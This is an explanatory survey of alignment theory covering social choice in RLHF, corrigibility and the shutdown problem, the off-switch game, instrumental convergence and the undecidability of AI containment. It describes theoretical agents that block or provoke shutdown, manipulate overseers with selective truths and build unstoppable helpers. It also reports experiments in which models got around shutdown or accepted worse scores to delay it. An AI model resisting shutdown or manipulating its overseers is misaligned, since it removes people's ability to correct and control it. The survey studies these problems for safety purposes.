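Even if a developer could learn each person's reward function exactly, a chatbot with millions of users would need one policy, and its users disagree about what it should do. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn conflicting preferences into a collective decision, is best known for an impossibility theorem.

### Arrow's theorem

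In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that take everyone's ranking of some options and return one collective ranking. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list what he required of such a rule. In plain words:

- It must work for any rankings that people might submit.
- The collective ranking must compare every pair of options and must not go round in a circle. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
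- If everybody prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B (unanimity).
- The collective order of A and B must depend only on how each person orders those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- Nobody may be a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five requirements when there are three or more options. A majority vote meets them when there are two options, but with three, majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, one person might rank the options red, blue, green; another green, red, blue; and a third blue, green, red. Two out of three would then prefer red to blue, two blue to green, and two green to red.

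A standard proof uses the same pattern. A group is decisive if it gets its way whenever all its members prefer one option to another.

1. By unanimity, the whole population is decisive.
2. A group that can impose its preference on one pair can do so on every pair. Suppose it can put A above B against everyone else's wishes. Let its members rank A, B, C, and let everyone else put B above both A and C. Then A is above B by supposition and B is above C by unanimity, so A is above C. Nothing was assumed about how the others order A and C, so by independence the group can always impose A over C. Similar arguments cover the other pairs.
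3. Any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. Split it in half. Let one half rank A, B, C, the other half B, C, A, and everyone outside the group C, A, B. Both halves prefer B to C, so B is above C. If A is also above C, the first half has prevailed alone. If not, B must be above A, and the second half has prevailed alone.
4. Repeat step 3 until the group has one member, who is a dictator.

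The proof depends on the rule using only people's rankings. A rule that also used how much people cared could favor the first half only when its members cared a great deal, so winning one case would not give them power over every case.

### What RLHF does when people disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a single reward and treats disagreement between raters as noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain what it does when the disagreement is real. They assume that the developer knows what share of people, $P(y \succ z)$, prefers any answer $y$ to any other answer $z$, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. Training then settles on rewards $r$ that satisfy, for every answer $y$,

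$$\underset{z}{\text{average}}\;P(y \succ z)\;=\;\underset{z}{\text{average}}\;\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}.$$

The left side is the answer's actual win rate against the other candidates, and the right side is the win rate the model predicts. The right side rises with $r(y)$, so answers with higher win rates get higher rewards. Ranking options by average win rate is the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

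Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the result with five people choosing a colour.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from two people who rank red, green, blue | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Points from three people who rank blue, red, green | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Borda total | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Reward under Bradley–Terry | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0 |

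Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best. Training that compared every pair equally often would produce the rewards in the last row. These rewards imply that 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, but the true figure is 40 per cent.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this as a failure because they think the majority's favourite should win. But red is everyone's first or second choice, while two people like blue least. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and a developer might want that for some questions.

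Green's effect on the result is harder to defend. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Adding green, which nobody ranks first, makes red the winner. In a chatbot's training data, the candidate answers depend partly on chance, and they may include many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. To use it, someone must define how similar two answers are.

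In practice, according to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before they fit the reward model. The method then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an option wins, and blue wins both of its contests. "RLHF is the Borda count" is therefore true of the standard model with unprocessed votes, but not of every system trained with RLHF.

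### A limit on alignment or a guide to procedure?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, treats the theorems as a limit. Mishra infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers align a model while treating all raters equally. Mishra bases the stronger conclusion that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible" on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen proved that no rule can always respect unanimity and also give each of at least two people the final say over some private matter.

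Mishra's example has two raters and three outputs: a certain party is fascist (1), it is not fascist (2), and its agenda is too complicated to classify (3). One rater ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences requires ranking 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this leads to an inconsistency. But the order 2, 3, 1 meets both requirements and respects the raters' only shared preference, 3 over 1. There would be a real conflict if the second rater ranked the outputs 1, 2, 3. If the first rater decided between 1 and 3, and the second between 2 and 3, then 3 would beat 1 and 2 would beat 3. Since both raters prefer 1 to 2, every output would lose to another. Mishra's error does not affect Sen's theorem, which is sound.

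The bigger problem is the premise that the theorem applies to what developers are trying to build. Mishra counts a model as universally aligned only if it respects every user's private preferences, a much stricter standard than most developers have in mind. Arrow's theorem also doesn't rule out treating raters equally. The Borda count treats them equally and fails only one of the theorem's five requirements, independence of irrelevant alternatives.

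Conitzer and colleagues start from the same theorem and conclude that a designer who wants to avoid dictators and vetoes must weaken independence, and should then compare the procedures that remain. The choice of procedure can change the winner. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, and the Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and recounts, elects A. Ranked pairs, which breaks a circle by ignoring its narrowest majority, elects B.

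The two positions are closer than they look, because Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build models for particular groups. These recommendations make sense only if some voting rules are good enough to use.

### What each way out costs

Weakening independence lets the result depend on which other options are on the list. A designer can instead drop the requirement that the rule work for any rankings. If the options lie on a line and everyone prefers those nearer to their own ideal, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, and the median voter's ideal wins. This works for questions such as how long an answer should be, but few moral disagreements fit on a single line.

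Using the strength of people's preferences avoids the theorem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem of John Harsanyi to justify taking a weighted sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi proved that a collective preference must take this form if it satisfies the usual axioms of rational choice under risk and is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. Harsanyi's theorem does not supply the weights, and someone has to put different people's utilities on a common scale. People also have a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 when two others give it 6. By reporting 0, the rater lowers the average from 5 to 4. The median would stay at 6, but it ignores how strongly people feel.

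The comparisons that RLHF collects may not show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If six people slightly prefer answer A and four would be badly hurt by it, the vote is six to four, just as it would be if all ten cared equally. Halpern and colleagues report how much reward can be lost as a result when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each person makes one comparison. Let $\eta$ measure how reliably people pick the answer they like better. For large $\eta$, every method has a worst case in which the best policy would give people about $\eta/2$ times as much reward as the policy the method chooses. For the Borda count, the worst-case factor is at least about $\eta$. Collecting two comparisons per person may be an easy remedy, since under mild assumptions two are enough to reveal how preferences are distributed across the population.

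A lottery removes the requirement that one answer always win. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to answers so that no other assignment beats it in an average majority vote. For the three people whose majorities form a circle, it gives each colour a probability of one third. For the five people in the table, it always picks blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates maximal lotteries by training a policy to win comparisons against every rival policy. Halpern and colleagues add that maximal lotteries achieve the best possible worst case, $\eta/2$. However, users may get different answers to the same question, and when a bare majority shares a favourite, the lottery always picks it.

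Developers could also train several models. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of diners splitting up to eat at different restaurants. They warn that using several models may divide people unnecessarily and that the resulting systems may come into conflict. Some decisions, such as who receives a donated kidney, require a single answer. For these cases, Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, provided that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of known features.

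### Axioms in training

A reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it cannot give each answer an independent score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They proved that training with Bradley–Terry, or with almost any other convex loss, sometimes violates unanimity, meaning that the model scores an answer below one that everyone considers worse. The Borda count never does this, so the failure comes from restricting the reward model to a weighted sum, not from the voting rule.

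In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the mechanism with a one-voter example. The voter gives weight 0.5 to one feature and 1 to another. Three answers have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1), so the voter values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05. The model's weight vector can have a length of at most 1. Two of the three comparisons involve the first answer, which differs from the others mainly in the first feature. Training therefore produces weights of about 1.00 and 0.06, and the model ranks the third answer below the second, although the voter prefers the third. With several voters, this can happen without an explicit limit, because large weights increase the training loss wherever people disagree.

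More flexible models do not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks. This is a worst-case result, and their counterexample gets larger as the model becomes more flexible. It uses 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

Hollender and Kraiczy argue that failing to respect unanimous preferences matters even though thousands of raters rarely all agree, because the voters can be principles instead of people. Some developers have a model compare answers by a few written rules. In that case, a violation means that an answer can get a higher reward than another even though it is both less helpful and more toxic.

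Several methods avoid or reduce such violations. Ge and colleagues construct a rule that respects unanimity and returns the majority's ranking whenever that ranking exists and the model can represent it. The rule fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the answer with the most head-to-head wins among those the model could put there without breaking unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training but change the data. They proved that linear rewards respect unanimity if the comparisons, treated as vectors in feature space, have equal length and are spread evenly over all directions, although the majority's ranking can still lose. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm that reduces both kinds of violation on synthetic and real data without eliminating them. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn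 that constraints may fail silently when training only encourages them.

There is also a tradeoff in how much detail a reward model receives. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three answers in a circle, each beating the next with two thirds of the votes. To fit these votes, each answer's reward would have to exceed the next by $\log 2$, which is impossible because the differences around a circle must add up to zero. With too little detail, the model treats different answers as the same, but more detail produces more of these circles. In their experiments, the fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail. The experiments measured prediction error, so they do not show which answer a divided public should get.

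### Objectives that leave some questions open

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets Arrow's theorem aside because its restrictions, such as the ban on comparing the strength of different people's preferences, may not apply to AI. The argument rests instead on population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Here the trouble remains even if everyone's welfare is known exactly. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several impossibility theorems in this field, and the simplest shows that four plausible principles lead round in a circle. With illustrative numbers:

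1. A million people with welfare 100 are at least as good as any number of people with welfare 3, whose lives are barely worth living.
2. A billion people with welfare 3 are better than the same number with welfare 2.
3. Those people with welfare 2 are at least as good as an equally large but very unequal population, in which a million have 101 and the rest have 1.
4. That unequal population is at least as good as the original million with welfare 100, because everyone in the million is better off and the extra lives are worth living.

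Steps 2 to 4 imply that the population of a billion people with welfare 3 is better than the original population of a million, which contradicts step 1. No exact utility function can satisfy all four principles, whether someone writes it down or a system learns it from human feedback.

Eckersley proposes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a single objective that ranks all outcomes. A system could instead use a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Eckersley proved that at least two comparisons in the circle must then be left unranked, because if only one were, the others would settle it. Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to different complete orderings. Every complete ordering breaks at least one of the $n$ principles in a circle, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore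 has a probability of $1/n$ or more of being broken, which is a quarter for the circle above. The system could act when one option is clearly better and otherwise ask a person.

The theorems prove that we must give up at least one of these intuitions, but not that a system should stay undecided about which one to give up. Some philosophers reject the first principle and accept that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh a smaller, very happy population. Eckersley replies that building any such choice into a machine would be irresponsible while people disagree about it. That is a reasonable political argument, but it does not follow from the theorems. An undecided system still has to do something, and in a hospital, waiting for a person's answer is a decision that affects patients.

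Eckersley also offers two unproven conjectures about power. The first is that a powerful agent that is certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, because they might get in its way. The second is that an agent with an uncertain objective will not try to disempower others unless they threaten a wide range of objectives.

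## Can an agent be built to accept correction and shutdown?

A developer who cannot specify a goal exactly may still hope to correct the system later, but this works only if the system allows it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. It tolerates or assists attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports that they have broken. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

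To make the problem precise, they reduce it to a shutdown button. The programmers start with a utility function $U_N$, a rule that gives each outcome a number, as a first and possibly mistaken attempt at stating their goal. They want to turn it into a utility function $U$ that meets five requirements:

1. $U$ gives the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives no reason to prevent a press.
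3. It gives no reason to cause a press.
4. It gives a reason to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises $U_N$.

### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 4 if it shuts down, and the probability that someone presses its shutdown button is 0.5. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 7. If blocking the button reduces the agent's utility by 1, blocking is worth 9, so the agent blocks it. If shutting down is instead worth 14, doing nothing is worth 12. Causing someone to press the button is worth 13 if that also reduces utility by 1, so the agent causes the press. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general, and warn that an agent with no access to its own button might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press it.

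In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving up the third requirement and building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that designers can manage the risk of manipulation and that such an AI would act as a trip wire for dangerous capabilities.

Another option is to make the two outcomes equally good, an idea that goes back to Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. If the agent above receives a compensation of 6 on shutdown, doing nothing is worth 10 and blocking is still worth 9, so it no longer blocks. Soares and colleagues set the compensation for each possible first action $a$ at

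$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\,a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\,a],$$

where $U_S$ scores how well the agent shuts down. The agent then expects the same utility with or without a press. It does shut down when someone presses the button. Until then, it behaves exactly like an agent that believes nobody will.

An agent that acts on that belief has no reason to keep the button working. If the button breaks and repairing it would use up 0.1 units of utility, repair is worth 9.9 and leaving it broken is worth 10. For the same reason, the agent will not give up any utility to ensure that machines it builds can be stopped, however low $U_S$ is for unstoppable machines, because the compensation offsets the difference. The fourth requirement therefore fails.

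The compensation can also give the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, so the agent expects 5 if it just watches. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then go unpressed only on heads, so the formula would set the agent's total payoff after a press at 10 as well. The agent builds the arm because doing so raises its expected payoff from 5 to 10.

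These theorems concern one way of combining two utility functions. Soares and colleagues write only that "it seems possible" that no simple combination will work, so they have not proved that corrigibility is impossible. They thought a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. The fourth requirement looked harder to them because it conflicts with the fifth. An agent that maximises $U_N$ before the button is pressed devotes no resources to staying easy to stop, so someone has to decide how much it should devote.

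### From ordinary preferences to resistance

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves more general results that do not assume a utility function. In the First Theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. The theorem has six premises.

| Premise | What it means | Thornley's view of dropping it |
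|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | A preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer | Agents with a compensation term do this, but have the defects above |
| Backward induction | The agent plans using predictions of its own next choice | An agent that cannot think one step ahead is hardly useful |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | Whether the agent tampered with the button does not matter to it, only what follows | Promising, but gives no real assurance |
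| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects changes nothing | Hard to see how this would help |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Hard to see how this would help |
| Better chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y | Minimally sensible action under uncertainty seems to need this premise |

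Under these premises, an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. Most of the premises ensure that the three actions differ only in the chance of a press. "Better chances" then implies that the agent chooses the action most likely to bring about the outcome it prefers.

The agent would leave the button alone if it had no preference about the button being pressed, but the Second Theorem shows why that is hard to arrange. The theorem keeps the assumptions of option set independence and transitivity and adds completeness. Completeness means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or rates them equal. If the agent rates X and Y equal and prefers Z to X, it must also prefer Z to Y.

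Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. It can then be indifferent between a given short run and at most one long run, so it is indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other. By the First Theorem, it will often have a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

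Interference usually takes time and resources, which might be enough to deter the agent. The Third Theorem shows that this deterrent weakens as the agent becomes more patient. Suppose the agent would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step, and is indifferent to having a final step in which it discovers nothing. Transitivity then implies that it would give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. More patient agents are more useful, but they are also willing to give up more to control their shutdown buttons.

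Thornley uses the theorems to guide designers, who can be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone only if they are sure that it violates at least one premise. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proofs but argues that the third premise in the table may not describe an agent that someone has asked to stop. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it has found in the street, but drops it on command. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and an agent that cares somewhat about people's wishes is not indifferent between obeying the request and defying it.

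Thornley considered training agents to be averse to tampering with the shutdown button. But an agent trained not to block people's access to the button may have learned only that, and might still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. A sufficiently attractive opportunity might also outweigh the aversion. Thorstad replies that these gaps matter only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore emphatic warnings, which needs a separate argument. They disagree partly about the burden of proof, since Thornley wants assurance that an agent will not resist, while Thorstad wants evidence that it would. The theorems do not establish how likely resistance is.

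### Giving up completeness

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes dropping completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options without rating them equal. If it rated them equal, a small bonus added to one would make it prefer that one, but an agent with a gap in its preferences may still have no preference after the bonus is added.

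POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is a complete run of the agent. A fact-finding agent with such preferences prefers finding five facts to finding four in runs of the same length, but has no preference between runs of different lengths. When it can choose the outcome with certainty, it picks a length at random and then does the best it can for that length.

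Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, makes an agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is. Suppose blocking shutdown lowers the original agent's utility from 10 to 9 in a long run and from 4 to 3 in a short one. An ordinary agent still blocks because this makes a long run more likely, but a POST agent ignores that change and considers only the losses, so it doesn't block. If blocking didn't lower its utility, this reasoning would give the POST agent no reason to hold back.

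A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that they let an agent make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. For example, it might swap a short run with five facts for a long run with three, and then swap that for a short run with four. The agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up.

Thorstad objects that POST agents can perform badly. In a game where pressing a button extends the run, a POST agent presses it only about half the time, even if the longer run would let it collect far more coins. There is therefore no limit to how many coins it can miss out on. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday one. It compares an agent's result with the best possible result for the run length it chose, because rewarding total coins would teach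 the agent to prefer longer runs. The proposal therefore relaxes the requirement that agents pursue goals competently.

It does not fully meet the fourth requirement of 2015 either. A reply in the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST alone does not guarantee that an agent won't build helpers that resist shutdown. It adds that the easiest helpers to make are exact copies, which would share the agent's preferences, and that a POST agent would not give up anything to build helpers in secret.

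In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. first trained simple agents to behave this way on small grids, using a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues applied the method to larger neural networks and to two eight-billion-parameter language models. Training lowered the probability that Qwen3-8B gave to long runs from 0.995 to 0.487. Among runs of the same length, it almost always chose the best option, both before and after training.

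A harder test used 500 new prompts in which a model could accept a worse score at every length to make a longer run more likely. Training cut the average probability of this choice by about half. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, while the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, started at 0.42 and ended at 0.23. Under the theory, the probability should be zero. Before training, accepting a worse score to delay shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts. Afterwards, it was the most likely choice on about 1 per cent for Qwen and none for Llama. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so it had partly learned a cruder rule than the intended one. Both models were choosing between written options and had no real means of resisting shutdown.

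### An agent that is unsure of its goal

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has a reason to keep a human in control. The robot can take an action whose value to the human is $u$, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the human decide. It shares the human's goal but does not know $u$. Suppose it estimates that $u$ is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting then has an expected value of 2. If the human knows $u$ and chooses correctly, waiting has an expected value of 6, because the human allows the action only when it is good.

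The robot defers because the human's decision contains information the robot lacks. Let $q$ be the robot's probability that the action is bad, and let $e$ be the probability that the human decides wrongly. If a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 10, acting is worth $10(1-2q)$ and waiting for the human's decision is worth $10(1-q-e)$, so waiting is better only if $e<q$. A robot that thinks the action is 40 per cent likely to be bad will therefore defer to a human who errs less than 40 per cent of the time, but one that is 99 per cent sure the action is good will stop deferring once the human errs more than 1 per cent of the time.

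If the robot's confidence is justified, deferring less gives the human more of what they want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that, when the human is imperfectly rational, an agent that acts on the person's underlying preferences can do better than one that follows instructions literally. Deferring less is dangerous when the robot is confident but wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which programmers' errors in the robot's model of the reward remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands.

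Soares and colleagues had already raised this objection. They imagined an agent that tries to maximise people's internal satisfaction and is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would try to learn which drug people prefer, but would resist attempts to stop it drugging them, because it is not uncertain about the goal its programmers need to correct.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, call the original game's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's choices unrealistic, and analyse both players' strategies in full. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that real AI agents by default behave as if their goals were settled, in which case the game's good result would not apply to them. The paper says the conjecture is not a theorem and has rivals.

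### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids relying on the agent's doubts by rewarding deference directly. The agent's utility has five parts, in order of priority:

1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for a person's approval, −1 for acting or switching itself off without it.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the chance that the off-switch works.
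3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing how well a set of side goals could be achieved.
5. **Task:** ordinary usefulness, which always lies between $-B$ and $B$.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights far enough apart that nothing can compensate for disobedience. For example, if $B$ and the largest possible impact penalty are both 1, the weights 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An agent that waits for approval but lies, has the largest possible impact and fails at its task gets $7-4-3-1=-1$. An agent that acts without approval but does everything else perfectly gets $-7+4+1=-2$, so waiting is always better.

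Nayebi proves that in a one-round version of the off-switch game, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait, tell the truth and minimize its impact, and to pursue the task within those limits. The agent defers even if the human makes mistakes. Giving the human more information cannot make the agent less willing to wait, as it could in an earlier version of the game by Garber and colleagues.

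A second theorem allows for learned utilities and imperfect planning. With the weights above, a model error of 0.01 and a planning error of 0.01, the probability of disobeying, lying or causing avoidable impact is at most about 12 per cent. Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, a kind of average, but the proof requires the error to be small in every possible history. Training data rarely supports the claim that it is, especially for the unusual situations where reward hacking occurs.

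The guarantee for many rounds is much narrower. Its proof needs the agent to discount future rewards steeply, unless designers clip the rewards, which Nayebi suggests but does not work through. Nayebi's limit on the discount factor is at most one third per step, but the true limit is below one ninth, because the first three weights must all exceed the fourth, and raising them also raises the bound on later rewards that the fourth must exceed. A reward two steps away then counts for less than 1/81 of an immediate one. The proof therefore covers only agents that barely look ahead, while Thornley's Third Theorem is about patient agents. The accompanying guarantee of net benefit to people requires the expected task utility to be at least $B$ in every round. Since $B$ is also the maximum, only an agent that already performs perfectly meets this condition, and the permitted error is then zero.

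Nayebi presents the construction as meeting all five requirements that Soares and colleagues set in 2015, but it changes some of them. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that works on its own until someone presses a button, whereas Nayebi's agent asks before every action. Nayebi meets the fourth requirement by assuming that every new agent has the same five utilities. The task always has the lowest priority, which removes the conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements. This clearly answers how much an agent should sacrifice for safety, but the construction requires people to review every step.

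The agent can also still manipulate the human. A true message can omit something important, and the agent sends whichever permitted message influences the human's decision in the way that best serves the task. Soares and colleagues had warned that penalizing deception encourages an agent to look for ways of influencing people that don't meet the definition of deception. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

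Nayebi also proves that no single reward can meet all the requirements in every environment where the agent can replace all its future rewards with a number more than twice as large as any genuine reward. The weighted sum of five utilities is also a single number, and the positive theorems exclude the tampering action by keeping the total reward in each round within a fixed bound. They therefore do not show that splitting the reward into parts is what avoids the impossibility.

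There is also no algorithm that can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. This follows by reduction from the halting problem. The result applies to arbitrary agents, such as one that an attacker has rewritten, and does not rule out a proof about one particular design. For a limited number of steps, Nayebi offers a fast test based on repeated simulation, but the proof for this test has a gap. The definition of safety requires the probability of a violation to be zero, but the test passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below one quarter. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would normally pass.

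### Does pursuing a goal mean resisting correction?

All these constructions respond to an informal argument that an agent, whatever its goal, will usually achieve more of it by continuing to run and by keeping that goal. In Stuart Russell's phrase, which Thornley quotes, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". On this view, corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, and the better an agent reasons, the more ways it will find around the constraints on it.

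Researchers have tried to formalize the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a result by Turner and colleagues that optimal agents tend to avoid states they can never leave, such as shutdown, because these states close off options. Krakovna and Kramár assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Under that assumption, they construct situations, unlike any in training, where most of those reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

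Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, which resembles the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems that past experience is no guide to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one, and it may similarly carry over a habit of honouring shutdown requests. Thorstad also points out that an agent can have several goals, including respect for what people want, so an action that serves one goal may not serve them all. *The Veto Variable* reports a related reply by Paul Christiano that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown may make corrigibility a stable attractor, a disposition that tends to restore itself after small departures.

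Experiments give each side some support. Thorstad describes a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2 per cent.

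Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained how to shut down, or when the models learned that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. Much of the original resistance may therefore have come from models trying to finish a task under unclear instructions. This is evidence against the idea that capable agents inevitably resist shutdown, but the stakes were low and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *ShutdownMod* (2026) makes broader testing easier by turning records of what agents did on other tasks into shutdown tests.

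## Can any procedure certify that a program is safe?

The shutdown experiments show what a few models did in staged situations. A developer would rather have a procedure that reads a system's code and certifies that the system will never resist shutdown or do anything else on a list of forbidden acts. Every AI system is a program, so the limits Turing found on answering questions about programs also apply to such a procedure.

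### Halting and harm

Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose an algorithm called Tester could always correctly determine whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then write a program called Contrary that takes the text of any program and uses Tester to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is yes and halting if it is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Tester predicts, so Tester is wrong about Contrary and cannot exist.

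Safety inherits the problem through a reduction. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
2. If T stops, do something harmful.

The new program is safe exactly when T never halts. A procedure that could sort every program into safe and harmful would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem uses the same trick for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that runs forever in silence lacks the property, and program Q has it. Then the program "run T on I, throw away the result, and behave like Q" has the property exactly when T halts on I. If the silent program has the property, the argument works with a Q that lacks it. The theorem applies only to behaviour, so anyone can still check whether a program's text is shorter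 than a hundred lines or contains an instruction to delete files.

### Can a superintelligence be contained?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies the reduction to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. The paper drew wide press coverage when a journal published it in 2021. Its theorem is the one above, that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm humans.

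A theorem about all programs does not by itself apply to any particular AI, so Alfonseca and colleagues add a premise. They assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, that its input (the state of the world) can contain any program, and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. Under this premise, the difficulty arises even for a single machine, because its input can vary. If the machine runs whatever program it finds in its input, then predicting its behavior on every input means predicting every program. They conclude that containment is "incomputable".

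The premise that a machine can simulate any program is too weak to support the conclusion, because the machine need not act on what the program contains. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Such a man could work through a program by hand and reach the line "harm humans" without harming anyone. The reduction works only for a machine that obeys any program it comes across, and high intelligence doesn't require such obedience.

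Their definition of containment is also demanding, because a control strategy must stop the machine when its action would harm people *and* allow the action otherwise. A strategy that blocks every harmful action and some harmless ones does not meet this definition, so the theorem does not rule it out.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard prediction is with the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find the machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it halts. When they wrote, nobody had settled the behaviour of about forty machines with only five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, but people were able to answer the question for each machine on the list.

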